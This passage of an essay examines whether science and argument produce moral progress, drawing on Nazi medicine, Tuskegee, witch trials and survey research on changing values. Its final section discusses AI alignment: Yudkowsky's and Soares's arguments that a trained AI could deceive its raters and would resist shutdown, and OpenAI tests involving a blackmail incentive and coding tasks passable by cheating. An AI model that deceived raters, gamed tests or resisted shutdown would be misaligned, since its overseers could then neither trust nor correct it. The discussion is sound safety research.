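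Embryo selection does not repeat the moral error as defined here, because parents decide rather than the state. The history even gives defenders an argument against a ban, which would again have the state rule on which children people may have. But private choice offers less protection if insurers or welfare offices begin to penalise parents who decline a test, and North Carolina's board showed how easily officials move from concerns about heredity to concerns about cost. Professional bodies call the tests premature, according to *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026), and scientists are divided. In *Embryo testing*, Ilic (2026) asks where to draw the line between information and selection, now that clinics can learn more about an embryo than is medically useful. Keeping the two separate will be hard, because few parents who have paid to have their embryos ranked will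 ignore the ranking.

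## Do scientifically advanced societies hold better moral views?

Many geneticists who supported eugenics were among the best of their time. Germany sterilised far more people under a eugenic law than any other country, and it was also a leader in science. By 1932, scientists working there had won about a third of the Nobel Prizes in science. (*The Nazi War on Cancer* (Proctor, 1999) puts the German share at half, which is too high.) German doctors were the first to discover that uranium mining can cause lung cancer and to diagnose a cancer caused by X-rays. Yet they were not slow to support Hitler, which is evidence that scientific skill does not make people decent.

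### Doctors in the Nazi party

*The Lancet Commission on medicine, Nazism, and the Holocaust* (Czech, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2023) reports that between 50% and 65% of German doctors had joined the Nazi party by 1945. No other academic profession had a comparable share. DrBicuspid's *Maxillofacial surgery's dark past in Nazi Germany* gives a lower figure of about 45% for doctors, against about 25% for teachers. Senior researchers were no more reluctant to join than ordinary doctors. *Historical analysis of the directors of university institutes of pharmacology in Germany* found that at least 63% of the men who ran these institutes under the Nazis were party members, though the regime could also favour members when filling these posts.

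*Why did so many German doctors join the Nazi Party early?* (2012) claims that more than half of German doctors had joined the party during the Weimar Republic, before Hitler took power. That can't be right, because the party's league for doctors had only about 3,000 members in January 1933, in a profession of more than 50,000. Most doctors who joined did so when membership could help their careers.

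Jobs were certainly part of the Nazi party's appeal to doctors. Jarausch (2012), in *The Perils of Professionalism*, describes how lawyers, teachers and engineers who feared unemployment listened to Nazi groups that wanted to exclude Jews, leftists and women. About 11% of doctors in the 1933 census were Jewish, so expelling them created thousands of vacancies. But lawyers joined the party less often than doctors, even though a larger share of them, about 16%, were Jewish. *The Nazification of German physicians, 1918-1937* (1998) suggests that the party also attracted doctors because it treated social problems as biological ones and offered medicine as the cure.

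From 1939, German doctors and nurses helped murder at least 230,000 people with mental illnesses and disabilities. In the central programme, T4, asylum directors filled in a questionnaire about each patient, and about 40 medical experts used the forms to decide who would die. Staff had gassed about 70,000 people by August 1941. Czech and colleagues report that the experts cared mainly about whether a patient could work, and much less about whether the illness was hereditary. A better understanding of genetics would therefore have saved few of the victims. Psychiatrists did not have to take part, and some refused without any apparent punishment.

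The protests that had some effect came mostly from families and churches. On 3 August 1941 the Catholic bishop Clemens von Galen condemned the killings in a sermon that people copied and passed around. Three weeks later Hitler suspended the transports to the gas chambers, but staff in ordinary institutions kept killing patients with drugs or by starving them.

### Sound science and false science

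Some research under the Nazis was very good. In 1939 Franz Müller, a young doctor in Cologne and a party member, compared 86 men who had died of lung cancer with 86 healthy men of similar age. Only 3 of the men with cancer had been non-smokers, compared with 14 of the healthy men. The odds of having smoked were therefore about five times as high in the cancer group:

$$\frac{83/3}{72/14} \approx 5.4.$$

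If smoking had nothing to do with the disease, this ratio should be close to 1. The estimate is rough because it depends on three men, and relatives had to answer questions on behalf of the dead. But Müller correctly concluded that tobacco was the main reason for the rise in lung cancer. Proctor notes that British and American scientists did not state this as strongly until the 1960s. Müller's paper never mentions race, and it cites at least three Jewish scientists with approval.

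The regime acted on such findings. The party banned smoking in its offices in 1939, and sixty of the largest cities banned it on streetcars in 1941. McFarland-Icke's review, *Robert N Proctor, The Nazi war on cancer*, points out that these health campaigns were only for people the Nazis considered "racially fit" and were meant to get more work and more children out of them.

Czech and colleagues reject the common belief that Nazi medicine was mostly pseudoscience. Four examples illustrate that whether an experiment was well designed was a separate matter from whether it was ethical.

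| Research | Quality of the science | Treatment of the subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Müller's study of smoking | Good, though small | Harmless |
| Tests of sulfonamide drugs at Ravensbrück | Followed a recognisable trial design | Doctors made infected wounds in 74 Polish prisoners |
| Cold-water experiments at Dachau | Poor; a 1990 review found the records unreliable | Many prisoners died |
| Search for a blood test for race, using Auschwitz prisoners | False; no such racial proteins exist | Josef Mengele chose his subjects as trains arrived at the camp |

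Respected scientists also worked on the false theories. The national research foundation funded the search for a racial blood test, and an institute run by the Nobel laureate Adolf Butenandt helped with it. In all, the historian Paul Weindling and his colleagues have documented more than 300 experiments on over 27,000 people.

The doctors could not claim ignorance of medical ethics either. In 1900 Prussia issued the world's first state rules on human research, after a dermatologist had injected girls and young women with serum from syphilis patients. National guidelines issued in 1931 required informed consent and remained in force in principle throughout the Nazi period. But doctors increasingly applied these protections only to people they counted as members of the German nation, so camp prisoners had no protection.

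### Harbin and Tuskegee

Japan had excellent medical research by the 1930s. In 1936 the army doctor Shiro Ishii set up Unit 731, a secret biological weapons centre near Harbin in occupied China. Researchers from leading medical schools infected prisoners there with plague, anthrax and cholera, and cut some of them open alive. Historians usually estimate that they killed at least 3,000 people at the centre, and germ attacks on Chinese towns killed many more. The physiologist Hisato Yoshimura tortured prisoners by freezing their limbs, and his finding that warm water thawed frozen limbs better than rubbing was correct and useful.

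After the war, American officials promised Ishii and his colleagues immunity in return for their data. A Soviet court tried twelve Japanese servicemen for germ warfare in 1949, but many people in the West dismissed the trial as propaganda. Most Japanese learned about the unit only in 1981, from a best-selling book by the novelist Seiichi Morimura. Here the apparent value of the science delayed exposure, because the Americans wanted to keep the results for themselves.

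In 1932 the US Public Health Service began to follow about 400 Black men with syphilis and 200 without it around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease progresses untreated. Staff told the men that they had "bad blood" and described painful spinal taps as free treatment. The researchers published their first results in 1936 and about a dozen more papers over the following decades. Any doctor who read them could see that the men were going without treatment, even after penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s.

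Few readers objected. Irwin Schatz, a young heart specialist, wrote to the researchers in 1965 and received no reply. Peter Buxtun, who interviewed patients with venereal disease for the Public Health Service, complained in 1966 and again in 1968. A panel made up almost entirely of doctors decided in 1969 to continue the study. Buxtun then took the story to journalists, and the Associated Press published it in July 1972. Medical readers had had the facts for 36 years, but officials ended the study only after the public became angry, within four months of the story's publication.

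### The case for reason

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that knowledge and reason have made people much less cruel. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), he links the decline of torture, slavery and savage punishments to the spread of printing and reading from the seventeenth century. He argues that reading led people to imagine other people's lives, and that anyone who reasons carefully will struggle to explain why their own interests should count for more than a stranger's. He also thinks that much violence depended on false beliefs, such as the belief that Jews poisoned wells. He regards Nazism as a revolt against the Enlightenment, even though the Nazis used modern science.

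In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker also responds to the example of Tuskegee. He calls the study unethical by today's standards but sets it against the hundreds of millions of deaths that public health has prevented. This is a good defence of medicine as a whole, but it doesn't show that medical training improves people's values, because a doctor can save many patients and still mistreat others.

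The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell make a narrower argument in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They hold that many moral errors depend on false factual beliefs, such as that women cannot reason well or that some races are fit only for servitude, and that better knowledge removes this support. They also argue that people extend moral concern to outsiders more readily when they feel safe, and that this concern shrinks when they believe outsiders carry disease or threaten their survival. A government can create that belief through propaganda. This fits Germany quite well. The Nazis described Jews as a deadly threat to a population that had recently been through defeat, hyperinflation and mass unemployment. On this theory, a country's science protects it from such moral errors only if the public hears the truth about the supposed threat.

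The end of witch trials is the best example in support of the claim that scientifically advanced societies hold better moral views. European courts executed some 40,000 to 60,000 people for witchcraft, mostly between 1450 and 1750. The main mistake was the factual belief that witches used magic to kill children and ruin harvests. If that had been true, many people of the time would have thought hanging them quite reasonable.

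In 1611 the Spanish inquisitor Alonso de Salazar Frías began investigating claims of witchcraft in the Basque country, where nearly 2,000 people had confessed or accused others. He questioned them separately about where they had met and how they got there, and their answers conflicted. He also ordered tests of the supposed witches' ointments on animals, which were unharmed. He reported that he had found no evidence of a single act of witchcraft, and in 1614 the Inquisition adopted much stricter rules of evidence. Executions for witchcraft became very rare in the areas it controlled. Salazar did this decades before Isaac Newton was born, so careful questioning seems to have mattered more there than a scientific picture of the world.

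The physician Johann Weyer published a famous attack on witch trials in 1563, but Britain did not repeal its witchcraft laws until 1735. Many judges stopped convicting well before they stopped believing in witches, because they doubted the proof in particular cases. But when educated people lost the belief too, they did not look for another reason to hang the old women who would once have been accused.

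Hostility to Jews in Germany survived the loss of its original justification. For centuries, Christians had justified it mainly on religious grounds, so a Jew could hope to escape some of it by being baptised. As religious arguments lost force among educated people in the nineteenth century, antisemitic writers increasingly relied on race, which baptism could not change. The racial theory was also false. Nazi officials had no physical test for who was Jewish, so their decree of 1935 classified people mostly by their grandparents' religion. This undermined the claim that the law rested on biology, but officials continued to enforce it.

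Something similar happened at Tuskegee. Officials first argued that the men were too poor to get treatment anyway. When penicillin made treatment cheap and effective, they argued that nobody would ever have another chance to do such a study.

Better knowledge seems to end an immoral practice when people engage in it because of a false belief. It does much less when people want the practice for other reasons and use the belief to defend it. The two cases can look identical before the belief is discredited, because a judge in a witch trial and a Nazi doctor could both sincerely cite the experts of their day.

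### Comparing countries

The German case shows that scientific skill doesn't guarantee decent values, because one counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee. Scientific knowledge may still help, but testing that requires comparing many societies to see how often those with more knowledge treat people better.

In surveys, people in richer and better educated countries tend to be more tolerant. In 2019 the Pew Research Center asked people in 34 countries whether society should accept homosexuality. In Sweden 94% said yes, and in Nigeria 7% did. There are large exceptions, however. South Korea is several times richer than the Philippines and spends a larger share of its income on research than almost any other country, but only 44% of South Koreans said yes, compared with 73% of Filipinos.

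Even a strong correlation could arise without science having any effect. Suppose that a country's tolerance depends on its scientific level with strength *a* and on its wealth with strength *b*, with everything measured in standard deviations. If science and wealth have a correlation of ρ, the correlation between science and tolerance will be

$$r = a + b\rho.$$

If science has no effect on tolerance (*a* = 0), *b* is 0.6 and ρ is 0.8, the correlation is still 0.48. A researcher could try to adjust for wealth, but rich countries also tend to have safer streets, less corrupt courts and weaker churches, and each of these could affect tolerance. Tolerant countries may also do better science because they let more people take part in it. Germany, for example, lost nearly a fifth of its university academics when the Nazis dismissed Jews and political opponents.

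Countries are not independent cases. In 1888 Francis Galton objected to a comparison of marriage customs on the grounds that neighbouring peoples copy one another. Sweden, Norway and Denmark share so much history that counting them as three separate cases in education's favour exaggerates the evidence.

The result also depends on which moral question the researcher asks. People in rich countries generally eat far more meat than people in poor ones, and much of it comes from factory farms. If we compared countries by the number of animals they keep in cages, education and wealth would probably look harmful.

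Changes in school-leaving laws give a better test, because they keep some people in school who would otherwise have left. Charlotte Cavaillé and John Marshall (2019) studied six such reforms in five Western European countries and found that at least one more year of secondary school made people less hostile to immigration later in life. But Bram Lancee and Oriane Sarrasin (2015), who followed young people in Switzerland, found that a person's attitudes to immigrants hardly changed as they got more education. Most of the difference between graduates and others seemed to come from who chose to study. These results can both be true, since the reforms affected teenagers who would have left school earliest, while much of the Swiss evidence concerned later education. It seems reasonable to think that basic schooling helps a little, but these studies are no reason to expect the same of advanced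 scientific training, such as a medical degree.

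## Does moral opinion move in a predictable direction?

Schooling seems to change moral opinions only a little, but a country's moral opinions can change greatly within a lifetime. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, note that in 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running poll of Americans, dropped the question. If someone in 1972 could have predicted which opinions would lose support next, moral change would depend less on accidents than the history of abolition suggests.

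### Arguments that work on everyone

Pontus Strimling, a researcher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, thinks that the direction of moral opinion is predictable. He and his colleagues call their account moral argument theory. It starts from a distinction that psychologists make between two families of moral argument. Arguments from harm, fairness and liberty are about what happens to individuals, while arguments from loyalty, authority and purity are about the group and its rules. The theory then goes as follows:

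1. People now and then hear an argument for an opinion they don't hold, and occasionally it changes their mind.
2. The issue limits which arguments each side can credibly use. Supporters of gay marriage mostly appeal to fairness and liberty, and opponents to purity and authority.
3. Harm, fairness and liberty matter to nearly everyone. Loyalty, authority and purity matter much less to liberals, so liberals move towards gay marriage more easily than away from it.
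4. Conservatives respond equally to both families of argument. Once some liberals have moved, conservatives hear the case for gay marriage more often than the case against it, and they follow.

Suppose that half of 1,000 liberals and half of 1,000 conservatives support gay marriage, and that everyone hears one argument from a random person. Of the 500 liberals who oppose it, 250 hear from a supporter. If one in five is persuaded, 50 switch. Of the 500 liberals who support it, 250 hear from an opponent, but arguments against gay marriage are only half as persuasive to liberals, so 25 switch the other way. Liberal support rises to 52.5%. Among conservatives, 50 people switch in each direction. In the next round, supporters slightly outnumber opponents in the population, so conservative support starts to rise too.

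Adding the theory's equations for the two groups together gives a simple result for the whole population:

$$\Delta m = d\,s\,a\,q\,l\,(1-m).$$

Here *m* is the share of people who hold the favoured opinion, *l* is the share of liberals who hold it, and *q* is the proportion of liberals in the population. The size of the opinion's advantage in argument is *a*, *d* is the chance of hearing an argument, and *s* is the chance that a suitable one persuades. In the model, opinion moves faster when the advantage is larger and when there are more liberals. The favoured opinion never loses support, and it stops gaining support only when everybody holds it.

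In 2019 the group tested the theory on 44 years of American polls, which covered 74 issues according to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*. Opinions with better arguments from harm and fairness gained ground, and those with a bigger advantage gained it faster. Strimling attributes the slow change on euthanasia to powerful arguments on both sides. A conference abstract by Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues contrasts the dramatic rise in support for gay rights with American opinion on abortion rights, which had barely moved. Nautilus quotes Strimling as saying that good arguments are not enough unless people are discussing the question.

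### Thirty-three questions in 94 societies

The United States might be unusual, so *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same pattern in two international surveys that began in the 1980s. The surveys had asked 33 questions about right and wrong more than once. To measure which side of each question had the better arguments, the researchers asked 965 people in the United States and Greece to rate how well each argument on a list could support either side, including the side they disagreed with. An opinion's advantage is its average rating for arguments about harm, fairness and liberty minus the opposite opinion's average. Greeks and Americans gave almost identical ratings.

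The group had registered part of the analysis in advance. The correlation between an opinion's advantage and its growth was 0.87 on ten issues in 50 societies, and 0.54 on 15 issues in 14 societies, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.83. In a further analysis of all 33 questions and 94 societies, it was 0.63, so the advantage accounts for about 40% of the differences in how fast opinions moved. Acceptance of homosexuality had the largest advantage and grew fastest. The odds that a person accepted it nearly doubled every ten years, enough to raise a country's acceptance from 30% to 45%.

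The trends were also fairly steady. Across 25 questions asked at least three times, changes in the earlier period had a correlation of 0.66 with changes in the later one. A random walk would have produced a correlation around zero or below, so moral opinion in recent decades has not moved at random.

The theory fails most clearly on immigration. Fairness favours giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, but support for this fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people reacted to growing numbers of immigrants and worried about the economic effects, which the theory does not cover. That seems likely, but if so, the predictions hold only while circumstances stay much the same. In the 35 countries with data, people also became slightly more willing to say that parents may beat their children, although the arguments from harm and fairness favour the opposite view. Strimling and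 colleagues don't discuss this second failure.

Recent American polls also fit poorly with the model, in which conservatives keep moving towards the favoured opinion as long as liberals are ahead of them. Gallup found that Republican support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2022 to 41% in 2025. Some supporters may have left the party rather than changed their minds, but it is hard to explain a 14-point drop in three years that way.

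It is also unclear whether the argument or the opinion comes first. The ratings come from people living after most of the change had happened, and nobody has directly tested whether people in 1980 would have given the same ratings. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* describes a study by Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues, who found that people in disputes about women's bodies often use arguments from harm strategically. If people usually choose a side for other reasons and then look for a respectable argument, good arguments could accompany moral change without causing it.

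*Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) reports an experiment that gives some support to the idea that arguments drive changes in moral opinion. In it, 375 Americans answered questions about their values and their positions on nine issues, including military spending, health care and same-sex marriage, and then read short arguments. Appeals to care and fairness moved both liberals and conservatives, while appeals to loyalty, authority and tradition moved only conservatives. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate* adds that people's values were a better predictor than their political affiliation of which arguments would persuade them. However, earlier experiments had given mixed results, and an opinion that shifts just after someone reads an argument may soon shift back.

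### Do adults change their minds?

Most shifts in adults' answers do seem to be temporary. Kiley and Vaisey used the panels of the General Social Survey, in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same questions three times over four years. Suppose a man opposes a policy in 2006 and supports it in 2008. If he has really changed his mind, his 2008 answer is the best guide to what he will say in 2010. But if he has a settled view and one of his answers reflected a passing mood or a misheard question, his two earlier answers are equally good guides. Kiley and Vaisey therefore predicted each person's third answer from the first two:

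$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \beta\,[\,\varphi\,y_2 + (1-\varphi)\,y_1\,].$$

If φ is 0.5, both earlier answers are equally informative and people have settled views. If φ is close to 1, changes last. The number β measures how predictable the answers are overall.

Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 items, mostly on attitudes and behaviour. About 40% gave no evidence of lasting change, and most of the others showed only a little (φ was just above 0.5, the value expected if no change lasts). One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If none of these changes were lasting, about half, or 129 people, would be expected to keep the new answer in the third interview, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the difference, 18 people, as evidence of lasting change. That is probably too low. The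 other 110 people went back to their first answer, and if people without a lasting change were equally likely to go back or keep the new answer, about 110 of the 147 kept it by chance. That leaves 37 lasting changes, less than 2% of the sample.

*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), their second study, applied a different statistical method to the same 183 items. They analysed three panels separately, which gave 536 sets of answers. Settled views fitted best in 71% of these sets and lasting change in 16%, and the rest were unclear. Lasting change was favoured in every panel for only three items: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun item is a useful check on the method because a gun stays in the home until somebody gets rid of it, so the method should detect lasting change there.

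These results suggest that much moral change comes from cohort replacement. If the youngest adults differ from the oldest by *g* percentage points, and adult life lasts about *L* years, replacement moves the average by roughly *g*/*L* points a year. A gap of 40 points and an adult life of 60 years give about 7 points per decade. Support for legalising marijuana rose quickly in the United States, but Kiley and Vaisey found only weak signs that individuals were changing their minds about it.

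Gay rights are different, because answers to all six questions on the subject showed lasting change. In Gallup's polls, support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 60% in 2015. If the young people entering the adult population had been 40 points more supportive than the older people who died, this replacement would have produced only about 13 of those 33 points, which suggests that many people changed their minds. Kiley and Vaisey attribute the change to the prominence of the issue and to political leaders, including President Barack Obama, changing their positions. Many people also learned in those years that a friend or relative was gay, which may have taught them something that arguments could not.

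The panel studies probably miss some lasting change, because careless answers look like temporary shifts of opinion. The 2020 method also can't detect a shift that moves everyone equally in the same direction, which a successful moral campaign might produce. Even if only a net 1% of adults moved the same way every two years, opinion would shift by 15 points in 30 years.

Strimling and colleagues say their process works within a generation, so the panel results weaken their account but do not refute it. Kiley and Vaisey found that on several questions, such as whether companies should make special efforts to promote women, only people aged 30 or under made lasting changes. If arguments mostly persuade the young, opinion could still move in the direction Strimling predicts, but only as fast as younger people replace older ones.

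Scientists look much more flexible than this. Most geologists accepted that continents move within four years of a decisive prediction, and a scientist's age usually makes little difference to whether they accept a new theory. But the public is slow to change its mind about facts too. Gallup found that 44% of Americans in 1982 and 37% in 2024 believed God created humans in their present form, although biologists had accepted evolution for about a century.

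### Moving apart in the same direction

Many social scientists long expected the world's values to converge. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people who grow up in prosperity and safety care less about obedience and survival and more about freedom and self-expression, so poor countries' values should come to resemble those of rich countries as they grow rich. Some evidence points to a common direction. A comparison of 18 countries between the 1990s and the 2010s found a general shift towards traits typical of rich Western societies. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports that norms about smaller matters have loosened too.

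But countries have also moved further apart. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. The spread of national averages grew over time for 27 of the 40 values they studied. It grew most for opinions on homosexuality, by 141%, compared with 94% for prostitution and 61% for euthanasia.

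Strimling's group and Jackson and Medvedev can both be right, because countries can move in the same direction and still grow apart. Suppose 20% of people accept homosexuality in one country and 5% in another, and the odds of accepting it multiply by 1.9 every decade in both. The gap between the countries grows from 15 points to 36 after forty years, then shrinks to 8 after eighty, when nearly everyone in both accepts it. Divergence has in fact slowed. In 33 countries with data for three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the differences between countries did not clearly change after that.

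This can't be the whole explanation, because some countries have moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who considered obedience an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. On the seven values that diverged most, Asian and African averages hardly changed. Strimling and colleagues checked whether different societies change alike by repeatedly splitting their countries into two random halves, and the halves always matched fairly well. But each half mixed countries from different continents, so the check could not show whether Africa and Europe had moved together.

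Wealth alone doesn't predict how moral opinion will change either. Canada and Hong Kong both went from about $25,000 per person in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Neighbouring countries have become more alike in their values. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that growing wealth may lead some non-Western countries to affirm their own traditions, though they don't claim to have shown this.

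### Truth, wealth, luck or conformity

The American philosopher Michael Huemer argued in 2016 that people are discovering moral truths. Over several centuries, societies in many parts of the world have turned against slavery, torture and the subjection of women, and towards democracy. Huemer describes these changes as one movement towards liberal values, by which he means respect for each person's equality and dignity and a dislike of needless coercion. In his view, people can perceive moral truths by intuition, and reformers who are less biased than their neighbours gradually persuade others. His best evidence is the breadth of the trend, since many unrelated causes would be unlikely to all move societies in the same direction.

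The Dutch philosopher Jeroen Hopster replied in 2020 that the causes need not be unrelated. Countries have adopted similar technologies and economies, children learn the values around them, and people learn from disasters such as wars. People also notice inconsistencies in their own principles, and societies that trade with each other need rules they can share. None of this requires moral truths that exist independently of people. Hanno Sauer's *Moral Teleology* likewise defends a direction in history without relying on such truths. Hopster's causes also help explain the timing. If people can simply see that slavery is wrong, it is odd that so few slave owners saw it for thousands of years.

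In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill offer three explanations that would each make the trend a poor guide to moral truth. The first is that liberal values spread in a single wave, and other values could have spread instead. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union the Cold War, they might be far more authoritarian. The second is that liberal values suit modern economies, so the trend could stop when the economy changes. The third is that countries conform to avoid war and to make trade easier. Britain's navy spread abolition in a similar way, Germany and Japan adopted democracy after defeat, and most dictatorships today at least pretend to be democratic.

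Moral argument theory doesn't show which of these explanations is right. A realist can say that arguments from harm and fairness persuade nearly everyone because harm and fairness are what really matter, while an anti-realist can say that they do so because nobody likes being hurt or cheated. The theory predicts which opinions spread easily, but false beliefs can spread easily too, as the belief in bloodletting did. If two explanations predict the same trend equally well, observing the trend should not change how much we believe either.

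To tell them apart, we need cases where they predict different things.

| Test | Moral discovery | Wealth and technology | One liberal wave | Conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societies develop without contact | Similar views | Similar views if equally rich | Different views | Different views |
| A liberal country becomes poor and unsafe | It mostly keeps its views | It loses them | It keeps them while liberal influence lasts | It keeps them while its partners do |
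| Liberal countries lose power | The trend continues | The trend continues | The trend stalls | Others copy the new powers |
| People can answer in secret | Same answers | Same answers | Same answers | Less liberal answers |

Societies that have had no contact with each other would give the best test, but hardly any are left. In China in the fifth century BCE, Mozi argued that people should care about strangers as much as about their own families, apparently without any influence from Greece. This shows that more than one culture can reach such an idea, but the idea did not become the general view in China.

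Researchers can use list experiments to study opinions that people hide. They show half the participants a few harmless statements and the other half the same statements plus a sensitive one. Participants report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to reveal their opinion of the sensitive one. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% of people agree with it. Katherine Coffman, Lucas Coffman and Keith Ericson used this method in the United States and found much more disapproval of gay managers than people admitted when asked directly. Jeffrey Lax, Justin Phillips and Alissa Stollwerk used it to study support for same-sex marriage and found no sign that people were hiding their opposition. Americans may sincerely support a right to marry while hiding some prejudice. If so, conformity explains part of what people say about homosexuality but not the change in their views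 on marriage.

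## What does this history suggest about correcting the values of AI systems?

A country's moral opinions usually take decades to change, but a company can train an AI system in months. Millions of people may then ask it for advice, so a mistake in its values could spread much faster than an old prejudice did. Yudkowsky thinks that, because of how developers train AI, such a mistake would also be much harder to correct than a mistake in the system's beliefs.

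### What the training signal leaves open

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, contains billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, pretraining, it guesses the next word of a text over and over. If it gave the correct word a probability *p*, it receives a penalty, or loss, of

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p.$$

A model that gives "Paris" a 1% chance of following "The capital of France is" has a loss, or penalty, of 4.6, while one that gives it a 90% chance has a loss of 0.1. After each batch of guesses, the training program shifts all the numbers in the model slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, people or other models rate the system's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The penalties and ratings are the training signal, and training does not correct anything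 that doesn't affect them.

In his 2022 essay for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky argues roughly as follows:

1. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, which raise the loss, so training corrects the belief. In his phrase, "reality hits back".
2. Developers can reward only the behaviour they see in training, and many different sets of values would produce the same good behaviour there.
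3. Nothing in the world penalises the wrong set. An AI can understand the world and plan well whatever it is trying to achieve.
4. In situations unlike those in training, an AI's abilities will therefore carry over, or generalise, better than its alignment, which is the match between what it pursues and what its developers or people at large want it to pursue.

To illustrate step 2, suppose a system's values amount to a yes or no on each of 30 kinds of moral choice, and training covers 20 of them. 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sets of values would pass every test. The same is true of beliefs, so the argument depends on step 3. An AI that acts on an untested false belief will sooner or later run into trouble and have a reason to revise it. The figure of 1,024 also exaggerates the problem, because training favours simple rules and most of those sets would not be simple. Yudkowsky replies that good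 reasoning has a simple core that training can find, but good values do not.

His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, yet few people make that their goal in life. For most of prehistory this hardly mattered, because wanting food and sex led to children anyway. Contraception then let people have sex without having children, even though their abilities had generalised well enough to take them to the Moon.

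Yudkowsky also thinks the ratings themselves are faulty. Human raters make systematic mistakes, and a system trained on their ratings will learn those mistakes too, much as doctors wrongly concluded that bloodletting worked from the patients who survived it. A capable enough system could also earn high ratings by deceiving the raters.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, gave his own version in 2022. He imagines a company that trains an AI to follow instructions in video games, to let its operators remove it from a game, and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the system becomes able to master subjects far outside its training, a change Soares calls a "sharp left turn", and it stops behaving well. He compares good reasoning to a well that many kinds of training push a system into. He thinks there is no similar well for good goals, and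 that the system's goal can be almost anything. Being switched off would interfere with nearly any goal, so he expects a more capable system to resist it.

Soares says in advance that correct answers to moral questions won't reassure him. That seems fair, since many slave owners could have answered questions about Christian ethics correctly. But discounting such answers makes his theory hard to test. He admits that people who doubt it now may keep doubting it until it is too late. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might systems that reach certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he can't say which levels.

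### Are values easier to learn than abilities?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Developers often train a separate program, a reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer. It can work well even as a small addition to the main model, which suggests to him that judging outcomes is easier than achieving them. Similarly, checking a proof is generally easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. Because people constantly write about their values, a language model also learns a great deal about those values by learning to predict text.

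His other two reasons fit the historical record badly. One is that a system unsure whether something is good can assume it is bad. This is sensible advice about a new virus, but an adviser who followed it in 1787 might have opposed abolishing the slave trade, since many people thought the consequences of abolition were unpredictable. The other is that people seldom mistake a bad situation for a good one. Yet generations of educated people saw nothing wrong with slavery, and most of the officials who approved sterilisations saw nothing wrong with them.

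Millidge acknowledges several open problems. Somebody still has to choose which values to teach. He doesn't fully understand how to instil them in a system that acts partly from trained habit and partly from planning. A powerful model that optimises directly against a weaker reward model may also find answers that score well but are bad.

The two sides are partly thinking of different systems. If an AI is firmly motivated to do what people want, that motive can guide it well beyond what anyone knows how to do, just as a person can oppose making a dangerous virus without knowing how to make one. Millidge's view is also more plausible while people check each step of the work, because they can say what they think of each new option.

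The harder case is a system that keeps learning by itself, proposing ideas, keeping those that work and building on them. It will correct many of its false beliefs, because programs that rely on them will crash. If it has also picked up a slight tendency to tell people what they want to hear, it may notice this, but it will get rid of the tendency only if it already cares more about honesty. Its discoveries will also give it options that no rater considered, and a motive that led to good behavior in training may then lead to behavior no one expected. Tests on closely supervised systems can't establish what would happen in that case.

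### Describing good behaviour and rewarding it

Researchers can still measure how far good behaviour spreads in current models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of midtraining, a stage after pretraining in which developers train a model on a chosen set of documents. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained the first on 230,000 invented news stories, film plots, lectures and similar texts about AIs that choose to behave well, and the second on the same number about AIs that choose to behave badly. The third got none. All three then had the same reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training that might hide the effect.

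The three versions scored in the expected order on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, but the effect faded on tests less like the documents. On all but two of the tests in ordinary chat, the version trained on good examples scored about the same as the one trained on bad examples. The good examples helped in a scenario that gives a model an incentive to blackmail someone, but the version trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. On tests that required the models to carry out tasks, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating, the three versions had about the same average score.

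This result weakens the case for making AI good by giving it edifying stories, but it also suggests that stories about evil machines do less damage than some people fear. OpenAI suggests that reading about misbehaviour may simply make the issue more salient to a model, however the stories end. The experiment used one set of documents and one model, and using more text or training on it earlier might have had a larger effect.

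A different OpenAI team had much better results from rewarding good behaviour directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They compared it with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. The new model did better on 44 of 53 separately designed tests, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three.

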